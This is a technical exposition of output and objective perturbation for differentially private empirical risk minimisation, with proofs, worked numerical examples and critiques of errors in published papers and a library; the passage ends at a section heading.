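# Output and objective perturbation for differentially private empirical risk minimisation: how the two methods work and how the choice of noise affects them

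## Background: training a model under differential privacy

Differentially private empirical risk minimisation means fitting a model to personal records and publishing it without revealing much about any one record. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses a model's parameters to minimise the average error on the training data, as in logistic regression and support vector machines. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs. It dates from a 2006 conference paper, whose journal version is *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017). The US Census Bureau and several large technology companies now use it, and NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as relatively mature but with too few standards.

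*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009; journal version 2011) gave two methods for convex models, output perturbation and objective perturbation, each named for where it adds random noise. Researchers still start from these methods. For example, *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) uses both to solve convex ERM problems.

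### Regularised empirical risk minimisation

A dataset D contains n records. Each record is a pair (x, y), where x is a vector of d numbers describing a person and y is a label, +1 or −1, such as whether the person has a certain disease. Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that ‖x‖ ≤ 1, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. Real features rarely satisfy this bound, so whoever trains the model must first rescale or clip them, choosing the scale without consulting the private data.

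A linear model is a vector θ of d parameters, and it predicts the label from the sign of θᵀx. Logistic regression also turns θᵀx into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−yθᵀx)) for the label y. Its loss on a record is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label:

ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), with z = yθᵀx.

A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, a coin-flip costs log 2 ≈ 0.69, and a confident mistake costs roughly |z|. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty on large parameters:

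J(θ, D) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢθᵀxᵢ) + (Λ/2)‖θ‖².

The number Λ is the regularisation strength. In ordinary statistics the penalty is used to prevent overfitting, but the privacy proofs also depend on it. In papers that sum the losses, or that write the penalty as Λ/(2n), Λ must be n times larger to give the same model. We write θ̂(D) for the minimiser of J.

The proofs rely on four properties of the loss and the penalty. Two of them concern the curvature of the objective, meaning its second derivative along a given direction.

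- The loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph; any θ with zero gradient is therefore a minimiser, which lets both privacy proofs work with gradients alone.
- The penalty makes J strongly convex, with curvature of at least Λ in every direction, so the minimiser is unique and one record cannot drag it far, which is what output perturbation depends on.
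- The first derivative of ℓ is at most 1 in size, so one record adds a vector no longer than 1 to the sum of gradients, and both methods scale their noise to that limit.
- The second derivative of ℓ is at most a constant c, so one record adds at most c to the summed curvature; only objective perturbation needs this.

Logistic loss meets all the conditions on ℓ. Its first derivative, −1/(1 + e^z), lies between −1 and 0, and its second derivative, 1/((1 + e^z)(1 + e^(−z))), has a maximum of 1/4 at z = 0, so c = 1/4. The hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 − z), does not meet the conditions because it has a kink at z = 1. Chaudhuri and colleagues replace the kink with a smooth curve over a region of half-width h. This gives c = 3/(4h), so a closer approximation to the hinge loss has a larger, and therefore worse, c. Their conditions also exclude the popular penalty on the sum of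 absolute parameter values, since it has kinks and is not strongly convex.

### Why the exact minimiser is not private

The minimiser θ̂(D) is a deterministic function of the data, and replacing one record generally changes it. The original output then has probability one before the replacement and zero after it, so no finite factor bounds the ratio of the two probabilities. As Dwork and colleagues point out, the only deterministic algorithms that satisfy differential privacy are those that ignore their input.

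Regularisation alone does not make it private to release the exact minimiser. A larger regularisation parameter Λ brings the minimisers for two neighbouring datasets closer together, but anyone who has the parameters at full precision can still tell them apart, however close they are.

This may sound like a technicality. It isn't, at least against an attacker who knows a lot. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, considered someone who knows every training record except one, and showed that this person can recover the missing record exactly from a trained logistic regression. In the notation above, the gradient of J is zero at the minimiser, so

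Σᵢ yᵢ ℓ′(yᵢθ̂ᵀxᵢ) xᵢ + nΛθ̂ = 0.

The attacker can compute every term except the one for the unknown record, and gets that one by subtraction. It is the unknown x times an unknown number. If the model has an intercept, the first entry of every x is the same known positive constant, so the attacker can recover x by rescaling the term until its first entry equals that constant. The attacker can also recover the label y, because ℓ′ is always negative and so the term's first entry, before rescaling, has the opposite sign to y. The attack works whether or not the model overfits.

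Balle and colleagues concede that such an attacker is unrealistic. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) assumes a much weaker one, who sees the model before and after one person's record is deleted and has other samples from the same population, but none of the training records. For linear regression, the difference between the two parameter vectors, multiplied by the regularised covariance matrix of the data, is again a multiple of the deleted person's x. The attacker estimates that matrix from the other samples. The reconstruction was nearly perfect for linear regression, and for logistic regression on random features of small photographs it produced recognisable copies of the deleted images. Yet standard membership inference, which guesses whether a given record was in the training set, did hardly better than chance against a single linear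 model trained on census-survey data. Simple models can therefore appear safe in a routine test and still reveal a whole record to someone who can compare the versions trained with and without it.

### Pure differential privacy

Two datasets are neighbours if they have the same size and differ in one record. A randomised algorithm A satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε (ε-DP) if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of outputs,

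P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S).

The probabilities are taken only over the algorithm's random choices. The data are fixed, and the inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs that no one would ever collect. Since D and D′ can be swapped, the bound holds in both directions.

Suppose an attacker has narrowed the data down to D or D′ and uses the published model to test which it was. If the attacker wrongly picks D′ with probability α when the data is D, they correctly pick D′ with probability at most e^ε·α when the data is D′. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so an attacker with a 5% false-alarm rate correctly identifies D′ at most 8.2% of the time.

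The guarantee does not cover what a study teaches about people in general. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a smoker whose insurance premium rises after a medical database shows that smoking causes cancer. The study would have reached that conclusion without his data, so under this definition it leaked nothing about him.

Some papers treat two datasets as neighbours when one record is replaced, and others when one record is added or removed. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) calls the first convention *bounded differential privacy* and the second *unbounded differential privacy*. Under the bounded convention, an algorithm may publish the number of records, n, exactly. A replacement amounts to one removal and one addition, so an ε guarantee under the unbounded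 convention gives only a 2ε guarantee under the bounded one. Comparisons of noise levels between papers need to account for this factor of two.

Anything computed from the private parameters alone, including predictions, has the same privacy guarantee as the parameters. Privacy losses from separate releases based on the same data add up, so two ε-DP outputs together satisfy 2ε-DP. Output and objective perturbation draw their noise once, whereas the privacy analysis of DP-SGD (stochastic gradient descent with noise at every step) must cover thousands of small releases. Choosing the best of several values of Λ by testing them on the private records also adds to the privacy loss, and Chaudhuri and colleagues give a private procedure for this tuning.

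### Sensitivity and the Laplace mechanism

To hide one record's influence, the noise has to be large compared with that influence. The sensitivity of a function f is the largest distance its value can move when one record changes:

S(f) = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ over all neighbours D and D′.

For a single number q(D) with sensitivity S, the standard recipe is to publish q(D) + η, where η follows the Laplace distribution, with density proportional to e^(−ε|η|/S). The proof takes one line. At any output t, the ratio of the densities under D and D′ is

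exp( (ε/S)·(|t − q(D′)| − |t − q(D)|) ) ≤ exp( (ε/S)·|q(D) − q(D′)| ) ≤ e^ε,

where the first step is the triangle inequality and the second is the definition of S. The quantity S/ε is the scale of the noise. Its standard deviation is √2·S/ε, although Chaudhuri and colleagues give S/ε as the standard deviation by mistake.

Replacing one person in a dataset of 10,000 changes the share of positive labels by at most 1/10,000, so at ε = 0.5 the noise added for privacy has a standard deviation of about 0.0003. If half the population is positive, the ordinary sampling error of that share is 0.005, more than seventeen times larger, so privacy adds very little error to a single average. Keeping the added error small is harder for a parameter vector with a hundred coordinates.

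### Privacy loss and approximate differential privacy

The privacy loss at an output is the logarithm of the ratio of the output's densities under D and D′. It measures how strongly the output favours D over D′. Since the output is random, so is the loss, and Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, restates the definitions in terms of its distribution. Pure ε-DP means that the loss never exceeds ε. (Dwork and colleagues use "privacy loss" for the parameter ε itself.)

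Guaranteeing that the loss never exceeds ε requires a lot of noise in high dimension. For the Laplace mechanism above, with q(D) and q(D′) S apart, the loss equals ε whenever the noise pushes the output away from q(D′), which happens half the time. Steinke then considers many numbers, all of which change when one record changes, and adds independent Laplace noise to each. The loss now reaches its maximum only if every noise term pushes its number away from the corresponding value for D′. With 100 numbers, the probability of that is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, yet the noise must be large enough to keep the loss within ε even in that case.

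Approximate differential privacy, or (ε, δ)-DP, lets an algorithm disregard such events by adding an allowance δ:

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

An algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, its privacy loss Z is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The exact condition is slightly weaker and requires only that the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)) be at most δ. An output whose loss exceeds ε by 0.1 then counts for only about a tenth of its probability, while one with a very large loss counts almost in full. Gaussian noise can satisfy this condition because large losses are rare, but it never satisfies pure differential privacy because its privacy loss has no upper limit.

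The allowance δ has to be small because the definition does not limit what an algorithm can reveal with that probability. Dwork and colleagues describe an algorithm that publishes each record in full with some small probability. If that probability is δ, the algorithm satisfies the approximate definition even with ε = 0, yet it exposes nδ of the n people in the dataset on average. They therefore advise keeping δ much smaller than 1/n.

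### A running example, and where the noise goes

An example of the sizes involved is logistic regression on n = 10,000 records with d = 100 features, regularisation strength Λ = 0.01, ε = 0.5 and, for approximate privacy, δ = 10⁻⁵. This δ is a tenth of 1/n, which is somewhat loose; Steinke gives 10⁻⁶ or less as an illustration.

The penalty contributes curvature of at least nΛ = 100 to the summed objective, while any one record contributes at most 1/4, so no single person changes the shape of the objective much. The size of the noise can be judged against the length of the minimiser θ̂. The objective equals log 2 at θ = 0 and its minimum can be no higher, so (0.01/2)‖θ̂‖² ≤ 0.693 and θ̂ has length at most 11.8. A random vector of length 0.1 could well be harmless next to parameters of that size, but one of length 10 would overwhelm them.

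Output perturbation computes the minimiser θ̂(D) exactly and then adds a random vector scaled to the minimiser's sensitivity. Objective perturbation draws a random vector b before training, adds the linear term bᵀθ/n to J, and releases the minimiser of the sum.

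## Output perturbation: adding noise to the trained parameters

Output perturbation extends the Laplace mechanism from a single number to a whole parameter vector. In the version of Chaudhuri and colleagues, the inputs are the dataset D, the regularisation strength Λ and the privacy parameter ε, and the algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the exact minimiser θ̂(D) of the regularised risk J.
2. Draw a random vector b with density proportional to exp(−β‖b‖), where β = nΛε/2.
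3. Publish θ̂(D) + b.

The density of b depends only on its length, so every direction is equally likely. A larger β makes long vectors rarer. We call b gamma noise because its length follows a gamma distribution. The formula for β comes from a bound on how far the minimiser can move when one record changes.

### How far one record can move the minimiser

Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets that differ only in their last record, with minimisers θ₁ = θ̂(D) and θ₂ = θ̂(D′). The bound is

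‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ ≤ 2/(nΛ).

Both gradients vanish at their own minimisers, so ∇J(θ₁, D) = 0 and ∇J(θ₂, D′) = 0. Since J has curvature of at least Λ in every direction, its gradient must change by at least Λ times the distance between any two points. Formally,

Λ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² ≤ (∇J(θ₁, D) − ∇J(θ₂, D))ᵀ(θ₁ − θ₂) ≤ ‖∇J(θ₁, D) − ∇J(θ₂, D)‖ · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖,

where the second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ and using ∇J(θ₁, D) = 0 leaves Λ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ ≤ ‖∇J(θ₂, D)‖. Subtracting ∇J(θ₂, D′), which is zero, changes nothing, so

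Λ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ ≤ ‖∇J(θ₂, D) − ∇J(θ₂, D′)‖.

The two objectives on the right share the penalty and n − 1 records, so everything cancels except the loss gradients for the old record and its replacement, each divided by n. Each gradient has norm at most 1, so the right-hand side is at most 2/n, and dividing by Λ gives the bound.

*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the same argument to derive the bound 2RC/(nΛ) for regression, where R limits the length of the feature vectors and C limits the slope of the loss. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* gives the bound as 2L/Λ, where L is the largest possible length of one record's gradient. This looks different only because that paper writes the penalty with weight Λ/n.

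### Why the noise gives ε-DP

Suppose the algorithm publishes some vector θ. If the data was D, the noise must have been b₁ = θ − θ₁, and if it was D′, the noise must have been b₂ = θ − θ₂. The ratio of the two densities at θ is

exp(−β‖b₁‖) / exp(−β‖b₂‖) = exp(β(‖b₂‖ − ‖b₁‖)) ≤ exp(β‖b₂ − b₁‖) = exp(β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖).

The inequality follows from the triangle inequality, as in the proof for a single number. Substituting β = nΛε/2 and the bound 2/(nΛ) gives e^ε. This holds at every θ, so integrating over any set of outputs gives the definition of ε-DP.

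Output perturbation does not involve the second derivative of the loss, so it also works with the Huber loss, a smoothed hinge loss whose second derivative jumps at two points.

### Drawing the noise

A program can draw the length and direction of b separately. In d dimensions, a sphere of radius r has surface area proportional to r^(d−1), so the length of b has density proportional to r^(d−1)·e^(−βr). This is the gamma distribution with shape d and scale 1/β, which standard numerical libraries can sample. For the direction, the program draws a vector of d independent standard normal numbers and divides it by its length. Multiplying the direction by the random length gives b.

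In the running example (n = 10,000, d = 100, Λ = 0.01, ε = 0.5), the sensitivity is 2/(10,000 × 0.01) = 0.02 and β is 0.5/0.02 = 25. The noise has a mean length of d/β = 100/25 = 4, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The mean length is therefore 200 times the sensitivity. The density of b is highest at zero, but in 100 dimensions the region near zero has so little volume that short vectors almost never occur. With a single parameter, the mean length would be 0.04.

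A noise vector of length 4 is substantial compared with a minimiser whose length is at most 11.8. It has a milder effect on any one prediction because the noise is spread over 100 directions. For a person whose feature vector has length 1, the noise changes the score θᵀx by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.4. If the exact model gave this person a probability of 0.70, a change of one standard deviation would move that probability to 0.61 or 0.78.

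Chaudhuri and colleagues use a cruder estimate of the noise vector's length in their accuracy theorems. They treat the length as a sum of d exponential variables and require all of them to be small at once. This shows that the length is below d·log(d/p)/β with probability at least 1 − p. For p = 0.05, this bound is about 30 in the running example, whereas the true 95th percentile is 4.7. The typical length grows in proportion to d, and the extra logarithm in their theorems comes from the method of proof.

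### Support vector machines and kernels

Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues (2009) independently developed output perturbation for support vector machines in *Learning in a Large Function Space*. Their proof covers losses with kinks, so it applies to the hinge loss without smoothing. They add independent Laplace noise to each weight, so they need a bound on the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, which can be √d times the Euclidean distance. Their bound on the Euclidean distance is 4/(nΛ), twice Chaudhuri and colleagues' figure, because they adapt a looser argument from the theory of algorithmic stability. With the running example's numbers, their noise would have a length of about 11 instead of 4. The looser bound doubles the length, and using Laplace noise in each coordinate increases it by a further factor of √2.

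Rubinstein and colleagues also deal with nonlinear kernels, which let a support vector machine draw curved boundaries between classes. Such a classifier is usually published as a weighted list of training records, which reveals those records completely. They instead approximate the kernel with random cosine and sine features, whose frequencies they draw without looking at the data. The classifier is then a vector of weights on these features, so they can add noise to the weights and publish them with the frequencies. Chaudhuri and colleagues use the same approximation for their own kernel methods.

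### Where the method breaks down

The mean length of the noise is 2d/(nΛε), so dividing Λ by ten makes the noise ten times longer. The minimiser may also grow as the penalty weakens, but its maximum length, √(2 log 2/Λ), rises only by a factor of about three. With the other numbers of the running example unchanged:

| Λ | Sensitivity bound | Mean noise length | Maximum length of θ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
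| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 4 | 11.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 40 | 37 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 400 | 118 |

At Λ = 0.001 the noise vector is longer than any possible minimiser. Increasing Λ reduces the noise but pulls the parameters towards zero, so the best Λ for private training is often larger than the best Λ without privacy. Chaudhuri and colleagues' accuracy analysis allows for this difference in Λ, while Rubinstein and colleagues compare the private and non-private models at the same Λ.

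Even a very noisy minimiser can show roughly where the true minimiser is. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization: Efficient Algorithms and Tight Error Bounds* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) uses half of ε on output perturbation to find a small ball that probably contains the true minimiser, and the other half on a different private method that searches inside the ball. Later algorithms repeat output perturbation in several phases.

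Another weakness is that the bound must cover the worst possible dataset. Suppose that n − 1 records have feature vectors of zero and the last has a feature vector of length 1. Only that record affects the direction of θ, and flipping its label moves the logistic regression minimiser by almost exactly 1/(nΛ), half the bound. In real data, the other records usually add curvature to the objective, so changing one record moves the minimiser less. The algorithm cannot simply measure this curvature and reduce the noise, because the noise level would then depend on the private records.

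Output perturbation does not reduce its noise when the data add curvature to J, and how much this matters depends on Λ. With feature vectors of length at most 1, the logistic loss adds at most 1/4 to the curvature summed over all directions, or an average of at most 0.0025 per direction when d = 100. At Λ = 0.01, the penalty supplies most of the curvature, so little is lost by ignoring the data's contribution. At Λ = 0.0001, the data could supply 25 times as much curvature as the penalty, and the noise would be no smaller.

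The proof also assumes that the solver finds the exact minimiser, but iterative solvers only approach it. *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2021) therefore calls this version of the method "conceptual". If a solver stops once the gradient of J has length at most γ, strong convexity implies that its output is within γ/Λ of the minimiser. The outputs for two neighbouring datasets are then at most 2/(nΛ) + 2γ/Λ apart, and scaling the noise to this larger distance restores the privacy guarantee.

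The correction is tiny when the solver can run for long enough. In *Towards Practical Differentially Private Convex Optimization*, Iyengar, Near and colleagues reached γ = 1/n² with standard solvers on all their datasets, though for a variant of objective perturbation. With that γ, the noise for output perturbation would grow by a factor of only 1 + 1/n. They still describe a method based on stochastic gradient descent (SGD) as the "only practically feasible variant of output perturbation", which seems too strong. Inexact solutions are a more serious problem when the dataset is so large that training must stop after a few passes.

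### Bounding the training run instead of the minimiser

The SGD method comes from Wu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*. SGD shuffles the records and goes through them one at a time, moving θ a small step against the gradient of each record's loss. Wu and colleagues leave this procedure unchanged and add noise once, to its final output. They scale the noise to the sensitivity of the training run itself, so the run does not have to reach the minimum.

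To bound that sensitivity, they follow two runs, one on D and one on D′, with the same starting point and the same shuffled order. Most steps use a record that both datasets share. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step size η is not too large, such a step never increases the distance between the runs. At the record that differs, each run moves by at most ηL, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL. Each pass visits that record exactly once, so after k passes

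distance ≤ 2kLη.

This bound needs no penalty at all, but it grows with every pass.

With a penalty of strength Λ, every step also shrinks the existing distance by a factor of 1 − ηΛ. Wu and colleagues let the step size fall as 1/(Λt) at step t, so the factor becomes (t − 1)/t. (They also cap the early steps, which does not change the result.) If the runs meet the differing record at step t, the distance grows by at most 2L/(Λt). The later factors multiply to

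t/(t + 1) × (t + 1)/(t + 2) × … × (kn − 1)/(kn) = t/(kn),

which leaves 2L/(Λkn) at the end of training. The record comes up k times, so the total is at most 2L/(nΛ), however many passes there are. SGD can therefore run until it converges without needing more noise.

With L = 1, this equals the bound for the exact minimiser. Wu and colleagues also count the gradient of the penalty in L. Since they limit the length of θ to 1/Λ, this gives L = 2 and doubles the noise. The doubling is avoidable, because the penalty acts the same way on both runs and contributes only to the shrinking.

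The random shuffled order does not depend on the contents of the records, so the privacy proof can treat each order separately, and averaging over the orders preserves the guarantee. Gamma noise then gives ε-DP, and Gaussian noise gives (ε, δ)-DP. At nearly the same time, *Efficient Private ERM for Smooth Objectives* (2017) applied similar reasoning to gradient descent that uses the whole dataset at every step.

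SGD usually averages the gradients of a small batch of b records at each step. With a constant step size, this divides the bound by b, because the differing record has only 1/b of the weight in its step. In the running example without a penalty, a step size of 0.01, ten passes and batches of 50 give a sensitivity of 2 × 10 × 0.01/50 = 0.004, a fifth of that of the exact minimiser. But this run takes only 2,000 steps, each moving θ by at most 0.01, so it may stop well short of the minimum.

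### What Wu and colleagues measured

Wu and colleagues built their method into Bismarck, a system that trains models inside a PostgreSQL database, with about ten lines of Python. They compared it with two algorithms that add noise at every step: a 2013 method by Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate, and a shortened version of the noisy SGD of Bassily and colleagues. Both of these required changes to the database's C code. They ran two to three times slower than training without noise with batches of 10, and up to six times slower with single records. Wu and colleagues' method, which adds noise once at the end, took almost no extra time.

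The accuracy tests used logistic regression on three main datasets, which were handwritten digits (MNIST, reduced from 784 to 50 dimensions), a protein dataset with 74 features and a forest-cover dataset with 54. With settings tuned on public data, output perturbation's test accuracy was up to four times that of competing methods. The fourfold difference must come from the ten-class digits, since guessing already gets about half the answers right in a balanced two-class problem. On the protein data, Bassily and colleagues' method came very close to output perturbation. On the forest data, with 498,010 training records, output perturbation nearly matched non-private training at ε of about 0.05, while Bassily and colleagues' method did so only at ε above 0.4.

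On the digits, extra passes also lowered accuracy when there was no penalty. At ε = 4 with single-record steps, accuracy fell from 0.71 after one pass to 0.45 after twenty. Batches of 10 raised the twenty-pass accuracy back to 0.71.

The results with a penalty are less reliable. Wu and colleagues also divide the bound by b there, with b = 50. But with step sizes of 1/(Λt), b cancels out, because larger batches weaken the differing record's influence on each step but leave fewer steps to shrink the distance afterwards. A run that converges ends near the exact minimiser whatever the batch size, and the minimiser's sensitivity does not depend on b. These experiments therefore appear to use too little noise for the stated ε, and their accuracy is probably too high. The results without a penalty do not have this problem.

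Their recipe for drawing gamma noise also wrongly samples the direction vector from inside the unit ball. The vector should have length exactly 1. Sampling inside the ball shrinks the noise and makes its density infinite at zero, which violates pure differential privacy.

Wu and colleagues' convergence proof covers only a single pass over the data. For convex losses without a penalty, the privacy noise adds at most 2dLR/(ε√n) to the expected excess risk on the training data, where R is the maximum length of θ. Iyengar and colleagues point out that this bound falls only as 1/√n, compared with 1/n for objective perturbation.

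## Objective perturbation: adding a random linear term before training

In objective perturbation, the random linear term makes the minimiser random enough to publish, so the method does not need a bound on how far the minimiser can move. Chaudhuri and colleagues state the algorithm for a generalised linear loss, one that depends on θ only through θᵀx. The algorithm takes the same inputs as output perturbation, plus the bound c on the second derivative of the loss.

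1. Compute ε′ = ε − 2 log(1 + c/(nΛ)). If ε′ is positive, set Δ = 0.
2. If ε′ is zero or negative, set Δ = c/(n(e^(ε/4) − 1)) − Λ and reset ε′ to ε/2.
3. Draw a gamma noise vector b, with density proportional to exp(−β‖b‖), where β = ε′/2.
4. Publish the θ that minimises J(θ, D) + bᵀθ/n + (Δ/2)‖θ‖².

The linear term adds the same vector b/n to the gradient at every θ and does not change the curvature. Part of the privacy budget covers the effect of one record on the curvature, and ε′ is the part left for the noise. Δ is extra regularisation for cases where covering that effect would otherwise use up the whole budget.

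In the running example (n = 10,000, d = 100, Λ = 0.01, ε = 0.5), logistic loss has c = 1/4 and nΛ is 100. The deduction is 2 log(1.0025) ≈ 0.005, so ε′ ≈ 0.495. The mean length of b is d/β = 200/0.495 ≈ 404. This is much longer than the minimiser, whose length is at most 11.8, but the algorithm does not add b to the parameters. It divides b by n and adds the result to the gradient, which shifts by about 0.04. For comparison, the gradient of the average logistic loss at θ = 0 has length at most 0.5.

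### Why the published minimiser is ε-DP

The proof for output perturbation relies on the output being a fixed vector plus noise, so it does not apply here. In objective perturbation, the noise affects θ through an optimisation that depends on the private records. Chaudhuri and colleagues instead work backwards from the output to the noise. The case Δ = 0 comes first.

At the minimiser the gradient of the perturbed objective is zero. Multiplying it by n and rearranging gives

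b = −nΛθ − Σᵢ yᵢ ℓ′(yᵢθᵀxᵢ) xᵢ.

The right-hand side, written b_D(θ), gives exactly one noise vector for each θ. Each noise vector also leads to exactly one θ, because a strongly convex objective has exactly one minimiser. The dataset D therefore determines a one-to-one map between noise vectors and outputs.

The density of the output follows from the change-of-variables rule. A small region around θ with volume V corresponds to a region of noise vectors with volume V · det H_D(θ), where

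H_D(θ) = nΛI + Σᵢ ℓ″(yᵢθᵀxᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

is the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, of the summed objective nJ, and I is the identity matrix. If ν is the density of the noise, the density of the output is

p_D(θ) = ν(b_D(θ)) · det H_D(θ).

The determinant is the Jacobian factor of the map. It equals the product of the curvatures along the d eigenvectors of the Hessian. Where the objective curves sharply, a wide range of noise vectors leads to almost the same θ, so the output density is higher there. (Chaudhuri and colleagues print this factor upside down. It does no harm, since their bound also holds with the two datasets swapped.)

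Suppose D and its neighbour D′ differ in one record, which is (x, y) in D and (x̃, ỹ) in D′. The ratio p_D(θ)/p_D′(θ) is the product of a ratio of noise densities and a ratio of determinants, and the proof bounds each factor separately.

For the noise densities, compare the two noise vectors that would have produced the same θ. The penalty and the n − 1 shared records cancel, which leaves

b_D(θ) − b_D′(θ) = ỹℓ′(ỹθᵀx̃)x̃ − yℓ′(yθᵀx)x.

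Both terms have length at most 1, so the two noise vectors are at most 2 apart. By the triangle inequality, the ratio of their densities is at most e^(2β) = e^ε′. This bound on the distance does not depend on Λ, whereas for output perturbation it was 2/(nΛ).

For the determinants, write H_D′ = H_D + E, with

E = ℓ″(ỹθᵀx̃)x̃x̃ᵀ − ℓ″(yθᵀx)xxᵀ.

A matrix of the form xxᵀ has rank one, meaning that it adds curvature along a single direction. E therefore has rank at most two, and H_D⁻¹E has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, λ₁ and λ₂. This gives

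det(H_D + E)/det H_D = det(I + H_D⁻¹E) = (1 + λ₁)(1 + λ₂).

The absolute values of E's eigenvalues sum to at most 2c, and every eigenvalue of H_D is at least nΛ, so |λ₁| + |λ₂| ≤ 2c/(nΛ). Under this constraint, the product is largest when λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, so it is at most (1 + c/(nΛ))².

Multiplying the two bounds gives e^ε′ · (1 + c/(nΛ))², which equals e^ε by the definition of ε′. If Δ is positive, Λ + Δ replaces Λ throughout, and the formula for Δ makes the squared term equal to e^(ε/2). The determinants and the noise densities then each use half of the privacy budget.

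### The determinant missing from the 2008 version

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni introduced the method in a simpler form in *Privacy-preserving logistic regression* (2008). They used the same linear term, with β = ε/2, but neither the deduction nor Δ. In their proof, they also found the two noise vectors that produce a given output and showed that these vectors are at most 2 apart. They then set the ratio of the output densities equal to the ratio of the noise densities, with no determinants. Since Λ does not appear in that argument, they concluded that "for any value of λ, our algorithm is private" (their λ is Λ here). Chaudhuri and colleagues say that their 2011 paper corrects an error in the earlier argument.

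The 2008 conclusion was itself false. In a small counterexample, every feature vector in D is zero, and D′ replaces one of them with a vector of length 1. Under D, the output θ = 0 requires b = 0. Under D′, it requires a b of length 1/2, because ℓ′(0) = −1/2. At ε = 0.5, the noise density at that b is e^(−ε/4) ≈ 0.88 times the density at b = 0. But the new record also adds 1/4 to the curvature in one direction, which multiplies the determinant by 1 + 1/(4nΛ), or 3.5 if nΛ = 0.1. The output density at zero is then about 3.1 times as high under D′ as under D, while ε-DP allows a ratio of at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. Both densities are continuous, so the violation extends to a small region around zero.

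With ordinary amounts of regularisation, the mistake hardly matters. Chaudhuri and Monteleoni's learning curves used ε = 0.1, Λ = 0.01 and up to 14,000 training records. At 14,000 records the deduction from ε would have been 0.0036, so their algorithm satisfied the definition with ε of about 0.104. At 2,000 records, ε was about 0.125. Their simulation results are therefore still more or less valid. On artificial data with ten features and perfectly separable classes, objective perturbation had a test error of 14%, against 30% for output perturbation and zero for ordinary logistic regression. After they randomly flipped a fifth of the labels near the boundary, the errors were 19%, 33% and 5%.

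### When the regularisation is weak

The deduction depends on the ratio of nΛ to c. It is 1% of the budget in the running example, but it grows quickly as nΛ approaches c. With c = 1/4 and ε = 0.5, ε′ reaches zero at nΛ ≈ 0.88, or Λ ≈ 0.000088 for 10,000 records. Below that point, the algorithm switches to its second branch and raises the total regularisation to about 0.00019.

With the penalty ½‖θ‖², running the second branch, where Δ is positive, is the same as running the first branch with Λ + Δ in place of Λ. Δ is chosen so that the deduction at this regularisation strength is exactly half of ε.

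However, the algorithm switches too late. When Λ is just above the cut-off, ε′ is positive but tiny, so the noise is very large. Its mean length is about 20,500 at Λ = 0.00009, compared with 800 just below the cut-off. Anyone whose Λ falls in this bad range would do better to raise it to 0.00019 by hand, which is safe as long as the choice does not depend on the private records.

Part of the deduction is unnecessary. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, compare both Hessians with their shared matrix H₀, which contains the penalty and the n − 1 common records. Adding one record to H₀ multiplies its determinant by a number between 1 and 1 + c/(nΛ). Each dataset adds exactly one record, so the ratio of the two determinants cannot exceed 1 + c/(nΛ). Removing a record can only lower the determinant and adding one can only raise it, but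 the 2011 proof treats the two changes as if both could move the ratio in the same direction, so its bound is the square of this one.

Watkins and Arora use Gaussian noise, but the comparison of determinants does not involve the noise, so it applies to gamma noise as well. The deduction becomes log(1 + c/(nΛ)), half of the original. With the other numbers of the running example unchanged:

| Λ | ε′, 2011 deduction | Mean noise length | ε′, halved deduction | Mean noise length |
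|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 404 | 0.498 | 402 |
| 0.001 | 0.451 | 444 | 0.475 | 421 |
| 0.0001 | 0.054 | 3,724 | 0.277 | 722 |

At the regularisation strengths most people would use, the improvement is negligible, but at Λ = 0.0001 it shortens the noise vector by a factor of five.

IBM's *Source code for diffprivlib.mechanisms.vector* (2019) still follows the 2011 formulas. It computes ε′ with the doubled logarithm, falls back to the same Δ, and multiplies a random direction by a gamma-distributed length. Users could set the regularisation parameter, alpha, incorrectly because it corresponds to nΛ, not Λ. The running example therefore requires alpha = 100. The default of 0.01 would trigger the fallback to Δ for logistic regression at ε = 0.5.

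If feature vectors can have length up to R, one record adds at most cR² to the curvature, because xxᵀ has eigenvalue ‖x‖². IBM's code multiplies its curvature parameter by R only once, so the caller has to supply the other factor of R when R is above 1. The 2011 proof contains the same error, with ‖x‖ where ‖x‖² belongs, but this doesn't affect its result because R = 1 there.

### What the proof requires of the loss and the penalty

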